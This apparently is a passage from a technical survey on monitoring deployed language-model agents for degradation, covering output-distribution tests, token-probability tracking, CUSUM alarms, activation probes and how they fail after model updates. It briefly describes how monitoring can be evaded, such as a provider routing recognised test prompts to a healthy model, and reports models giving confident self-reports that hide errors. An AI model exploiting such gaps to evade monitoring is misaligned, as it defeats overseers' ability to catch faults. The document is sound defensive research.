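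Zhang and colleagues calculated how much harder these partial substitutions are to detect. Suppose a share ε of requests goes to the wrong model. If that model's responses are unmistakable, about 3/ε queries give the auditor a 95% chance of seeing one. If each response differs only slightly, the number of queries needed grows with 1/ε², so halving the share quadruples the number needed. Most of the commercial models they compared were close to the easier case. A typical pair took about 8 queries at a 40% share and 64 at 5%. These counts exclude pairs of models too similar for the test to separate.

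### Comparing features and meanings

A simpler approach compares one property of the text at a time. *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) compares features such as sentiment and vocabulary variety using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 70% of the reference's responses have fewer than 100 words but only 45% of the suspect's do, the gap at 100 words is 25 percentage points. With 200 responses on each side, chance produces a largest gap of 14 points or more only about 5% of the time.

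An operator who tests 20 independent features at a 5% threshold has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.25% per test here. Fisher's method instead combines the p-values of independent tests, which helps when several features each shift a little. For example, p-values of 6% and 8% combine to 3%. But features of the same text are often related, and treating them as independent exaggerates the evidence.

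Dima and colleagues found that simple features could distinguish between five OpenAI models. Those models differed in size and ability, so the result is only weak evidence that such features would detect slight damage. Unlike MMD, an alarm based on a single feature comes with a description of what changed, such as "responses got longer".

An operator can also compare the meanings of responses and ignore their wording. Rauba and colleagues convert each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compare how similar responses are within the reference sample with how similar they are between the two samples. "Targeted radiation therapy is suggested" and "We suggest targeted radiation therapy" should score as nearly identical. Their permutation test shuffles the responses rather than the similarity scores, because scores that share a response are correlated. A p-value above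 the threshold means only that the test detected no shift in meaning, so the wording may still have changed.

### Token probabilities and near-ties

An operator who samples text needs about 10,000 samples to reliably detect a rise in a token's probability from 50% to 51.2%, even if the healthy probability is known exactly. Some services return token probabilities directly. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the single letter "x", request one token and record the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. These vary slightly between identical requests because each request shares chips with other users' requests, so the researchers average over ten requests from each side of the comparison and run a permutation test on the difference.

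The method was tested on 290 altered copies of five models, many with only slight changes. It reliably detected the removal of 0.1% of a model's weights. The MMD test, despite its 77.4% detection rate, became reliable only when half the weights were removed.

Only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, returned these probabilities. For the rest, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for prompts on which two tokens are tied for first place. The model gives each token a score, and if two tokens lead the field, the first one's probability is:

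probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−*gap* / *T*))

Here *gap* is the first token's score minus the second's, and *T* is the temperature. Suppose a small fault widens the gap from 0 to 0.05. The first token's probability rises from 50% to 51.2% at temperature 1, but to 99.3% at temperature 0.01, which a handful of samples would reveal. If the two tokens aren't nearly tied, a low temperature hides the fault instead, because the model picks the same token before and after the change.

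The researchers looked for near-ties by trying short prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeping those that produced more than one answer. They found at least one such prompt on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. The table compares the methods and gives the cost of hourly monitoring at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices.

| Method | What the operator needs | Cost per year | AUROC for small changes |
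|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | A service that returns them | $0.14 | 0.92 |
| Near-tied prompts | Text at temperature 0 | $2.20 | 0.90 |
| MMD on 25 prompts | Text | $146 | 0.67 |
| 100 algebra questions | Text and right answers | $332 | 0.88 |

The near-tie figures come from the later study, which used nine models and a wider range of changes, so they are only roughly comparable with the others. In that study, MMD at temperature 0 scored at most 0.61 at the same cost, and reaching 0.88 cost $67 a year.

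Both teams also monitored live services. The token-probability method found 37 suspected changes on 29 of 189 endpoints in just over four months. None of the four providers asked about earlier suspected changes confirmed one. The near-tie method found eight changes on 53 endpoints in 23 days. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them, which had redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model.

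### One response and hundreds

The MMD test detected a 4-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B in every simulated trial. This seems to conflict with the quantization study by Izawa and colleagues, which also included Llama-3.1-8B. In that study, a classifier given one answer could barely detect whether a quantized model had written it.

How reliably degradation can be detected depends mainly on the number of responses. Suppose a healthy model uses a certain phrase in 50% of its responses and the quantized one uses it in 60%. Someone who sees a single response and guesses "quantized" whenever the phrase appears will be right 55% of the time. Among 250 responses, the healthy model will use the phrase about 125 times and the quantized one about 150 times, and each count typically varies by only about 8 by chance. Someone who guesses "quantized" whenever the count exceeds 137 will be right about 94% of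 the time.

A small, consistent shift adds up across responses, while random variation partly cancels out. Over *n* responses, the expected difference in the count grows in proportion to *n*, but the noise grows only in proportion to √*n*. A shift half as large therefore takes four times as many responses to detect.

The responses have to be independent. Zhang and colleagues emphasise that one long response is not equivalent to many short ones, because each token depends on those before it. A test that pools responses can also still miss a shift that is too small for the sample size. With 250 responses per side, Gao and colleagues detected the 8-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B only 8% of the time, at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

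### A difference is not a decline

In the stock example, the suspect wrote "looks" where the reference wrote "is". The test correctly detected this change, but the change did not meet the definition of degradation because both agents reported low stock equally often.

This happens on real services too. In one of the 37 suspected changes, on an endpoint run by the provider Chutes, the tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same. Chauvin and colleagues think this was a superficial change to the tokenizer, the software that converts between text and tokens. An upgrade would also trigger an alarm, because MMD measures how different two models are, not which is better. On a set of coding problems, the MMD between two versions of a model explained only 39% of the variation in the difference between their accuracies. Some pairs had a large MMD even though both versions solved under 10%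 of the problems, because they failed in different ways.

A harmful fault can also go unnoticed. In August 2025, for example, a serving fault occasionally put Thai words into English answers. If a similar fault ruined one response in 1,000, a service that handles a million requests a day would return 1,000 ruined responses daily. Yet a sample of 250 responses would have a 78% chance of containing none of them, and even if it contained one, that response would barely affect an average over thousands of pairs.

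*RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, measures the share of a fixed set of requests on which a new version chooses a different outcome, such as escalating a case instead of answering. Someone then inspects those requests, because a different outcome isn't necessarily a failure. This measure can't detect an answer that changes from right to wrong, so the paper recommends scoring correctness as well.

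An operator can also make the test respond to accuracy. MMD works with a kernel that records only whether a response passes an automatic check, but the check requires correct answers, so the test becomes a set of probe tasks. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) describes an alarm that needs no correct answers, for models that adapt to new data after deployment. The alarm's design limits how often it goes off when performance has not fallen. However, it can be slow to react to a real drop in performance because it relies on a pessimistic estimate of how strong the evidence is.

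### Changed users or a changed model

Live traffic provides plenty of outputs to monitor without extra test runs, but their distribution may change because users are making different requests. Suppose an agent's replies average 200 words for order queries and 300 for refunds. If refunds rise from 20% to 60% of requests after a faulty product goes on sale, the average reply grows from 220 words to 260. A monitor of reply length would raise an alarm, although the agent answers each kind of request exactly as before. Comparing refund replies only with earlier refund replies would help, but this works only for the kinds of request that the operator thinks to separate.

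Fixed prompts avoid this problem because the input is the same every time. If the responses change by more than chance allows, the cause must be in the weights, the serving software, the sampling settings or instructions that the provider adds to the prompt. The test can't distinguish between these causes, so it is too sensitive for an operator who only wants to detect a swapped model. *KBF* (2026) therefore uses factual questions that the reference model answers consistently, preferring ones that a cheaper model answers differently. It detected all 155 substitutions in its test and raised no false alarms on 16 unchanged endpoints, although with so few endpoints the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 17%.

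Fixed prompts, like probe tasks in a fresh session, miss faults they don't exercise, such as a wrong figure in an agent's memory or a broken tool. A test that checks only the first token would also miss a provider that shortens answers at busy times. A dishonest provider could recognise the test prompts and send them to a healthy model. Replaying a saved set of real requests, with their context, covers more of the agent's work and still keeps the input fixed.

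### Testing repeatedly over time

As with nightly probe tasks, false alarms accumulate when an operator repeats a test. An hourly test at a 5% threshold would raise about 438 false alarms a year on a healthy service. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) describes the same problem in medical trials whose results researchers check more than once. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but again make small, lasting changes harder to catch.

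CUSUM (cumulative sum), which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, accumulates evidence between tests. Let *x* be the day's difference from the reference, scaled so that a healthy agent averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Each day the operator updates a running total *S*:

new *S* = max(0, old *S* + *x* − *k*)

The allowance *k* makes the total drift back towards 0 while the agent is healthy. An alarm goes off when *S* exceeds a limit *h*. With *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 5, a week might look like this:

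| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x* | −0.4 | 0.3 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| *S* | 0 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 3.4 | 3.8 | 5.2 |

No single day is unusual, but the total passes 5 on day 7. If the daily scores are independent and follow a normal curve, these settings give a false alarm about once every 930 days and catch a lasting shift of one standard deviation after about 10 days. Testing each day separately would require a threshold of about 3.07 for the same false-alarm rate and take 52 days on average to catch that shift.

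Many monitors compute each score from a moving window of recent data, so neighbouring scores share most of their responses and are not independent, as the assumption requires. *Sequential Control of False Positives in Online Change Point Detection* (2026) instead simulates the monitoring process with no change present and chooses a limit that keeps the chance of any false alarm within a given period acceptably low.

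The choice of reference also affects which changes are detected. In their hourly monitoring, Chauvin and colleagues compared each group of 24 responses with the previous 24, and reported a change only when the difference was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. This method detects sudden changes with few false alarms, but it could miss a slow decline because the reference declines along with the agent. A fixed reference from a healthy period avoids this problem.

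The alarm limit also has to suit the agent. Şenol tuned a CUSUM alarm on GPT-4o-mini and applied it unchanged to two other models in conversations that switched to harder questions partway through. The alarm detected the switch within 33 turns in 6 of 18 conversations with Llama-3 70B and 1 of 18 with Gemma 3 12B.

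## Probes on internal activations

An operator can also look for faults in a model's activations with small classifiers called activation probes. A probe can score a single run, whereas comparing output distributions takes many responses.

### Building an activation probe

Suppose an engineer wants to detect wrong stock figures in the conversations of the stock-keeping agent:

1. Collect conversations with correct figures, and make a copy of each with one figure changed. Label the originals 0 and the copies 1.
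2. Run the model on all of them and record its activations at every layer, either at the last token or averaged over all tokens. Each layer gives a list of a few thousand numbers per conversation.
3. Fit a logistic regression to each layer's activations.
4. Choose the layer whose classifier best separates conversations that it did not train on.
5. Set the threshold for an alarm on further healthy conversations, for example at the score that only 1% of them exceed.

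Logistic regression turns the activations *a* into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)), where *z* = *b* + Σ *w* × (*a* − *mean*) / *sd*

The mean and standard deviation of each activation come from the training cases, and fitting sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. For example, if a model has only two activations, the first could be 1.5 standard deviations above its mean and the second 0.5 below. With weights of 2 and 1 and *b* = −1, *z* is 2 × 1.5 − 1 × 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, and the score is 0.82.

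This classifier is linear because it only adds up weighted activations. A larger classifier could compute something the model had not. For example, if the activations encode "36 + 59" and "85", it might learn to add and find the mistake even if the model had not. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) gives this risk as a reason for caution about larger classifiers, and adds that they need more training data.

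### Information that the model does not use

When a linear classifier scores well, that shows only that the information it detects is present in the model's activations. Researchers have often assumed that the model also uses that information, according to *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that activations can contain information that no later computation uses, such as leftovers from earlier processing. For example, the activations of the quantized models described earlier revealed their precision almost perfectly, but their answers did not.

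To find out whether a model uses the information a probe detects, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the model's behaviour changes too. A monitor can work without this test, but if the model doesn't use the information, the probe's score may be a poor predictor of what the model will do next.

### The Knowing-Saying Gap

Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, measured both abilities on the same runs. They wrote 500 arithmetic problems of two to four steps and turned them into conversations in which the model appeared to have already answered the earlier steps. This gave 1,400 traces, 500 of them correct. In the other 900, they replaced an earlier answer with a wrong one, without mentioning the change in the conversation, and recalculated the later steps so that the mistake carried forward as it would in a real run. Some of the wrong answers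 were too large by 1 or by a factor of ten. Others used the wrong operator, unit or percentage.

The study tested five model variants with 3 to 8 billion parameters. A failure counted only if the model answered correctly after the clean conversation and wrongly after the corrupted one. The table gives AUROCs for the activation probes and for the best of six uncertainty measures based on token probabilities.

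| Model | Activation probe: detecting the error | Activation probe: predicting failure | Token probabilities: detecting the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.985 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.997 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.994 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.993 | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning first | 0.989 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

The activation probes detected the planted error almost perfectly, but were no better than chance at predicting whether it would make the final answer wrong. The failure-prediction scores are less certain than the detection scores because the models were already bad at the task. Without reasoning first, they solved only 23–31% of the clean problems. The planted errors lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy by only about one percentage point, so the errors caused few of the failures.

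The models did not mention the problem. Without reasoning, none of them expressed any doubt in 258 traces each. When the researchers asked for a confidence score, the answers collapsed to the two ends of the scale, and the models were wrong about as often at one end as at the other. (Agents that had finished a long web search did much better at this.)

Letting Qwen3-4B reason before it answered left detection unchanged but cut its accuracy on corrupted problems from 27.9% to 1.2%. Its accuracy on clean problems also fell by more than half. The replies averaged only 90 tokens, which is very short for written reasoning, so the model may not have had room to finish.

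Goel and colleagues then used the activation probe as a live alarm. Whenever it went off, they tried one of three remedies. These are the results for 65 traces with Qwen2.5-3B:

| Remedy | Wrong answers rescued | Correct answers broken |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the model to recheck its work | 0 | 0 |
| Have the model write the previous step again | 21 | 16 |
| Sample several next steps and keep the one with the lowest score | 4 | 1 |

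Rewriting the previous step broke nearly as many answers as it fixed. The probe flagged 96–100% of corrupted traces before the rewrite and only 32–39% after it, but accuracy did not improve to match. This suggests that the activation probe detects something other than the direct cause of the wrong answers. Choosing among several next steps was safer, and on Llama-3.1-8B it fixed four answers and broke none, but the run took about ten times as much compute.

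### Why good detection can fail to predict failure

A detection AUROC measures how well a probe's scores separate corrupted runs from clean ones, while a failure AUROC, as Goel and colleagues define it, measures how well they separate corrupted runs that failed from corrupted runs that succeeded. If every corrupted run scores about 0.95 and every clean run about 0.05, detection is perfect, but the scores don't help predict which corrupted runs will fail.

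Suppose the stock-keeping agent's conversation contains a warehouse message with the correct figure, 408, and the agent's own note with the wrong one, 480. An activation probe might detect the conflict as soon as the agent reads the note. If orders for 50 units then arrive, the agent calculates that 430 remain. The true figure is 358, but both are above the reorder level of 300, so the agent is right not to reorder. If the orders total 140 units, as in the earlier example, it wrongly decides not to reorder. The probe's score is the same in both cases because it is computed before the orders arrive.

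The corrupted note is worth fixing in either case, but the score is no guide to whether the operator should stop the run.

### Failures that look like successes

An engineer could instead train an activation probe on outcomes, with successful runs as one group and failed runs as the other. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, found that such a classifier misses some kinds of failure much more often than others. They gave hard mathematics problems to two Qwen3 models, then restarted each failed attempt from many points along the way, usually 8 or 16 times per point. This sorted the failures into three types:

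- In a capability gap, the model almost never reached the right answer, even from the beginning.
- In a lost trace, it could still succeed up to a certain step but almost never afterwards.
- In a near miss, it could still succeed from every point tested.

The researchers counted a failure as missed if the activation probe gave the finished attempt at least a 50% chance of being correct.

| Type of failure | Missed, 4-billion model | Missed, 8-billion model |
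|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | 72% | 80% |
| Lost trace | 71% | 81% |
| Near miss | 49% | 47% |

The activation probe did worst on lost traces, the failures that retrying from the same point would not fix. Part of the difference came from other features of the traces, such as length and difficulty. After the researchers corrected for these, the probe still missed lost traces more often than near misses, by 12.5 percentage points in the larger model and 3.7 in the smaller one.

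The pattern depends on the probe's training. A second probe, trained partly on the success rates of the restarts, used the same activations but scored near misses higher than lost traces. An operator therefore can't assume that a high score means the same thing for two probes, even on the same model.

The first activation probe separated correct from incorrect attempts with an overall AUROC of 0.81. A classifier that used only eleven features of the text, such as how often the model checked its work, reached 0.77–0.78. The probe did better, but by less than the 0.05 the researchers had set in advance as the minimum for a real advantage.

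Finding the step where a trace was lost was harder still. For the smaller model, an activation probe trained to find this step came within two steps of it 46.3% of the time, compared with 46.9% for a rule that always guessed the same fraction of the way through the trace. A better probe might still work, because the labels were noisy and, for about half of the traces, the researchers had recorded the last step's activations at a position in an earlier step. For now, restarting the model from different points is a more dependable way to find the step.

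### Hard tasks and failing runs

A failure predictor can achieve a high AUROC by recognising hard tasks. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one agent attempted two programming tasks ten times each. It solved the first task nine times and the second once. A predictor that uses no information from the runs could give every attempt at the first task a failure score of 0.1 and every attempt at the second a score of 0.9.

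Ten failures and ten successes make 100 pairs of one failure and one success. In 81 pairs, the failure is from the hard task and the success from the easy one, and the predictor ranks them correctly. In 18 pairs, both attempts are at the same task and their scores tie, which counts as half. The predictor ranks the last pair incorrectly. Its AUROC is therefore (81 + 9) / 100, or 0.90, even though it doesn't distinguish successes from failures within either task. When the researchers compared only attempts at the same task, its AUROC was 0.50.

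In the agent records studied, more than 99.9% of pairs came from different tasks or different models. A predictor using only each model's failure rate on each task scored 0.945 on one collection, but 0.50 within a task.

Activation probes were trained on two models that had each attempted 500 programming tasks ten times. When comparing attempts at the same task after 1 to 10 turns, the probes performed at about chance, with an average AUROC of 0.509 for one model and 0.513 for the other. For the second model, the data ruled out an AUROC above about 0.55. The same method scored 1.00 on a test feature that contained the outcome, so the software was working. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) found the same pattern in mathematical reasoning, where an activation probe had an AUROC of 0.849 across problems but performed at chance when comparing attempts at the same problem.

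Failures were easier to predict later in a run and in weaker models. But when Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed one model's recorded runs with a limited token budget, stopping bad runs early helped only if the monitor's AUROC within a task was at least 0.84–0.93.

The same confusion can ruin an activation probe for degradation. In these experiments, activations identified the code repository an agent was working on with an AUROC of up to 1.00. If an engineer trains a probe on healthy runs from January and degraded runs from June, and the agent worked on different repositories in those months, the probe may learn to recognise the repositories rather than degradation. Running the healthy and degraded versions on identical tasks prevents this. Goel and colleagues did the equivalent by pairing every corrupted conversation with a clean version of it.

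### Persona vectors

An agent's character can also shift gradually, for example from careful to careless. Persona vectors, which researchers introduced in 2025, can track this kind of change. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the method needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language. It produces activations with and without the trait and takes the difference between the averages:

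persona vector = average activations with the trait − average activations without it

To read the trait during a conversation, an operator projects the current activations onto this vector, which measures how far they lie in its direction:

reading = Σ (*activation* × *vector*) / length of the vector

Suppose there are only two activations and the vector for the trait is (3, 4), which has length 5. Activations of (2, 1) give a reading of (3 × 2 + 4 × 1) / 5 = 2. If the activations later move to (3, 3), the reading rises to 4.2. Adding the vector to the activations during a run can also strengthen the trait, while subtracting it can suppress the trait.

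*The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked a similar direction, from other characters towards the usual helpful assistant, during long conversations with three models. The models moved away from the assistant most often in conversations about therapy and philosophy, and generally stayed stable in coding conversations. *ContextEcho* (2026), which measured character from the models' replies, found that drift was common in long coding sessions, one of which lasted 1,242 turns, though it varied widely between its 23 models. The two studies used different models, conversations and measures, so they don't necessarily conflict. But a steady reading on one persona vector is not enough to show that an agent's behaviour is unchanged. A change in the reading doesn't establish degradation by itself either, just as a change in output distribution doesn't.

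### Surface cues

The most serious doubt about the near-perfect detection scores is that the activation probes may have learned superficial features of the planted errors, such as unusual digits or units. Goel and colleagues ran two checks:

- They kept all versions of a problem together, so that the classifier never trained on a problem it would later face. AUROC changed by at most 0.003.
- They trained on four types of error and tested on the fifth. AUROC stayed at 0.916 or higher for every model and every type. Answers that were too large by 1 were among the hardest to detect.

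These checks rule out memorised problems and cues specific to one type of error, but not cues that all five types share. One of the study's results suggests that such cues exist. When the researchers averaged activations over all tokens, the AUROC was about 0.91 at layer 0, before the model has done any computation. Activations at that layer contain little more than which tokens are in the text, so a classifier that read only the words and digits might have done nearly as well.

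At the last token, by contrast, probes scored exactly 0.50 at layer 0 and about 0.89 at the next layer, so the model had moved information about the error to that token. It is still unclear how much of that information came from checking the arithmetic. A text-only classifier, like the one in the study of mathematics failures, would help to determine this.

### New faults and unavailable activations

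The five error types were all wrong numbers in short arithmetic conversations. Detecting an unseen type of wrong number is little evidence that the probe would also detect a missing instruction or an outdated web address. The adapter that Izawa and colleagues trained to report quantization failed when they changed only the quantization method. An operator can cover more faults by planting examples of each one, but only faults that someone has thought of.

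An activation probe can help detect a wrong figure only when something else in the context contradicts it. If the only stock figure in the context is an incorrect 480, the model computes the same activations as it would if the warehouse held 480 units.

An operator who rents a model usually can't read its activations. If the weights are public, the operator can save the exact tokens from a run and feed them to a local copy, as Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues did for their activation probes. This can reveal a problem in the context but not a fault in the provider's weights or servers, because the local copy doesn't share that fault.

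### When the fault changes the activations

An engineer trains an activation probe on one version of a model. If the weights later change, the same activation may no longer mean the same thing. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two models to recognise four properties of a prompt, such as whether it contained a harmful request or personal information, then altered the models without retraining the probes. AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of cases after quantization, but in 43% after fine-tuning and 54% after fine-tuning combined with 4-bit quantization. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) found the same contrast, with losses of 8–10 AUROC points after fine-tuning one model to refuse harmful requests.

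Classifiers that Duan retrained on the altered models recovered most of the loss, so the information had mostly moved rather than disappeared. Mapping the new activations back onto the old ones needs no labels, and in one set of tests it repaired all 111 cases that needed repair.

*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) found that ordinary rounding differences between runs changed fewer than one verdict in a thousand when the activation probe read the prompt.

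An activation probe can become unusable even when its AUROC barely changes. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts and then replaced the model with an updated version. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and fell by half or more in one. In the worst case, the rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058.

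AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, but the share of prompts that a threshold flags depends on the scores' values. If the scores of harmless prompts are normally distributed, a threshold 2.33 standard deviations above their average flags 1% of them. If an update raises every score by 1.3 standard deviations, the same threshold is 1.03 standard deviations above the new average and flags 15%. AUROC stays the same because the order of the scores hasn't changed. *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing* (2026) describes a similar effect across languages, with no change to the model. An activation probe trained on English still ranked problems usefully in other languages, but the same score could correspond to a different success rate.

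A probe's threshold is simple to reset after a planned model update. Shire and Kim ran a stored set of harmless prompts through the new model and moved the threshold so that the probe again flagged 1% of them. In their first nine comparisons, this brought the average false-alarm rate to within 4% of its target without new labels.

Resetting a probe's threshold could hide a fault. Suppose an activation probe measures signs of degraded weights, and its scores rise because a bad fine-tune has damaged the model. If the operator resets the threshold on the damaged model, its scores will count as normal. The operator should first find out why the scores rose, and use probe tasks to check whether performance fell. If the weights have not changed and the suspected fault is in the context, the original threshold should still be valid for similar work.

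A serving fault may not affect the activations at first. Anthropic's sampling bug acted after the model had computed its activations, so a probe that read only the activations on the prompt would not have detected it.

Activation probes depend partly on the system they are meant to check, because their input is the model's own activations. Self-reports depend on it more, because the model also has to interpret and describe its own state. A probe's classifier and threshold are outside the model, so a fault in the model can't alter them, and an operator can test or replace them without retraining the agent.

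## Combining the instruments into a diagnosis

Each instrument misses faults that another can detect. An activation probe can flag a corrupted conversation that probe tasks in a fresh session would miss. However, the activation probe can't measure how much worse the agent has become. A diagnosis therefore needs several instruments, and the operator has to know which faults each one can detect.

### What each instrument can see

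In these tables, a dagger (†) marks an entry that rests on reasoning. The other entries rest on experiments or incidents from earlier sections.

| | Serving software | Weights | Context | Surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reports | Probably miss a bug that puts no message in the context† | Missed quantization but revealed some harmful fine-tuning | Small models expressed no doubt about planted errors | Can repeat a tool's error message but miss silent changes† |
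| Consistency checks | Catch faults that make answers erratic† | Miss errors that recur in every run† | Agreement fell mostly after accuracy had collapsed | Miss an outdated procedure that every run follows† |
| Probe tasks | Catch widespread faults†; Anthropic's evaluations missed rarer ones | Caught a loss of 0.8 points with 25,000 questions | Miss faults in a fresh session but can catch them in a copy of the current state† | Catch a broken tool if a task uses it† |
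| Output monitoring | Found differences between providers of the same model | Caught most 4-bit versions but rarely an 8-bit one | Misses faults that its fixed prompts leave out† | Misses a broken tool unless the prompts use it† |
| Activation probes | Miss a fault that acts after the activations† | Separated 16-, 8- and 4-bit versions almost perfectly | Caught planted errors, perhaps partly from surface cues | Miss a change that leaves no sign in the context† |

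| | Access needed | Cost | Question answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reports | Text | One question | Failure prediction late in a run; detection only weakly |
| Consistency checks | Text from repeated runs | About 3 to 10 times the normal work | Failure prediction |
| Probe tasks | Text, known answers and, for a copy, the saved state | Hundreds of tasks to detect a five-point drop | Detection; localisation if the same tasks run under different conditions† |
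| Output monitoring | Text from the agent and a reference | From $0.14 to $146 a year for hourly checks | Detection of a change, which may not be a decline |
| Activation probes | Activations and labelled examples | Little per run, but new examples for each kind of fault† | Detection; at chance for failure prediction in the corrupted-arithmetic study |

An operator's access also determines which version of a test they can run. For example, *DiFR* (2025) describes a rank-based test by Zhu and colleagues that uses only one response per prompt from the suspect service. The operator must also run a reference model that gives token probabilities, and typically draws 100 responses from it. If the service itself returns token probabilities, a method by Chauvin and colleagues can detect a single step of fine-tuning.

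Localisation is the hardest question for any one instrument. In *ReCast*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that a model's activations only weakly distinguished the step where an agent's failure began from other steps. For faults in the agent's surroundings, logs of tool calls and errors are often a better place to start than any of the five instruments. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) provides 275 recorded runs for testing methods that search such logs, with ten kinds of injected fault and matching fault-free runs.

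### Two alarms with a shared cause

Suppose two tests each detect 80% of faults and raise a false alarm on 5% of healthy agents. An alarm from either test has a likelihood ratio of 0.80 / 0.05, or 16. The tests are independent if, among agents in the same condition, the result of one doesn't help predict the result of the other. In that case the ratios multiply, so two alarms have a combined ratio of 16 × 16 = 256. If the tests always give the same result, the combined ratio is still 16.

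Most pairs of tests fall somewhere in between. If each test flags a share *p* of agents and their results have a correlation *r*, then:

share that both flag = *p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*)

If the two tests' results have a correlation of 0.4, 70.4% of degraded agents and 2.15% of healthy ones are flagged by both tests, so two alarms together have a likelihood ratio of only 33. The table assumes a 10% prior chance of degradation.

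| Relation between the tests | Ratio for two alarms | Chance of degradation after two alarms | Chance of degradation after two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 256 | 97% | 0.5% |
| Correlation of 0.4 | 33 | 78% | 1.2% |
| Always the same result | 16 | 64% | 2.3% |

The damage comes mainly from joint false alarms. If the tests were independent, these would occur in only 0.25% of healthy agents. But a harmless model update could set off both an output monitor and an activation probe that still has its old threshold.

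Dependence also makes a second test less useful as a backup. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* points out that when two tests tend to agree, the second catches a smaller share of the cases that the first missed. In this example, the second test would catch 48% of them instead of 80%.

Medical researchers have measured how far real tests depart from independence. In *Defining the True Sensitivity of Culture for the Diagnosis of Melioidosis*, a study of five tests for a bacterial infection, all five were positive in 69 patients, but a model that assumed independence predicted 49. An operator can make the same comparison by running both tests on 1,000 agents known to be healthy. If the tests were independent, both would raise a false alarm on two or three agents. If both do so on 20, they share a cause of error, and the operator should use the measured joint rate instead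 of multiplying the two separate rates.

### A worked diagnosis

In this invented case, the stock-keeping agent has missed two reorders in a week. The operator runs four checks:

1. Ask the agent whether anything is wrong. It answers that it is working normally.
2. Give it 100 probe tasks in fresh sessions with no stored memory. It solves 91, about the same as last month.
3. Give the same tasks to copies of its current state. They solve 61, compared with 88 for healthy sessions of similar length.
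4. Compare its responses to fixed prompts with a saved reference sample. The test finds no difference.

Before the second check, the operator also has to make sure the tasks work. *ProbeAgent* (2026), a system for diagnosing agents, accepts a task only if a known correct solution passes and taking no action fails.

The agent's answer has a likelihood ratio close to 1, so the operator ignores it. The second and third checks use the same tasks and grader, so the operator treats them as one result. The operator estimated how likely each result is under each fault by planting faults in a test agent beforehand.

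| | No fault | Serving | Weights | Context | Surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before the tests | 20% | 15% | 15% | 25% | 25% |
| Chance that only the copy fails | 4% | 5% | 5% | 75% | 5% |
| Chance that the copy and the fresh sessions both fail | 1% | 65% | 75% | 5% | 65% |
| Chance that outputs stay the same | 95% | 30% | 20% | 95% | 95% |

For each location, the operator multiplies the starting probability by the chance of each result. For the context, this gives 0.25 × 0.75 × 0.95 = 0.178. The five products add up to 0.201, so the probability of a context fault is 0.178 / 0.201, or 88%. The next table gives this conclusion and two variations in which one result is different.

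| Results | No fault | Serving | Weights | Context | Surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the copy fails, outputs unchanged | 4% | 1% | 1% | 88% | 6% |
| Both fail, outputs unchanged | 1% | 13% | 10% | 5% | 70% |
| Only the copy fails, outputs changed | 2% | 24% | 28% | 43% | 3% |

If the fresh sessions fail too, the fault is more likely to be in the agent's environment. The fixed prompts don't use the agent's tools, so if their output hasn't changed, a fault in the model or server is less likely. A broken link to the warehouse database would explain both failures.

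If the outputs have changed instead, no location for the fault is more than 50% likely. The operator could run the copy's context on a healthy reference model. If that model also fails, the fault is in the context.

This calculation assumes there is only one fault and the output test is independent of the probe tasks. Both tests would probably miss a serving fault that affects very few requests, so 1% is too low for that kind of fault. Several faults can also occur together. According to Anthropic, each of the three changes in the April 2026 incident affected different traffic on a different schedule, so together they looked like broad, inconsistent degradation.

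### Replacing one component at a time

The operator now has a strong suspicion but hasn't confirmed it. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue that blaming an agent's history requires an experiment in which the operator saves the agent's state partway through a job, changes only the history it sees, and lets it continue. Someone who only reads the log can't distinguish the cause of a failure from something that happened alongside it.

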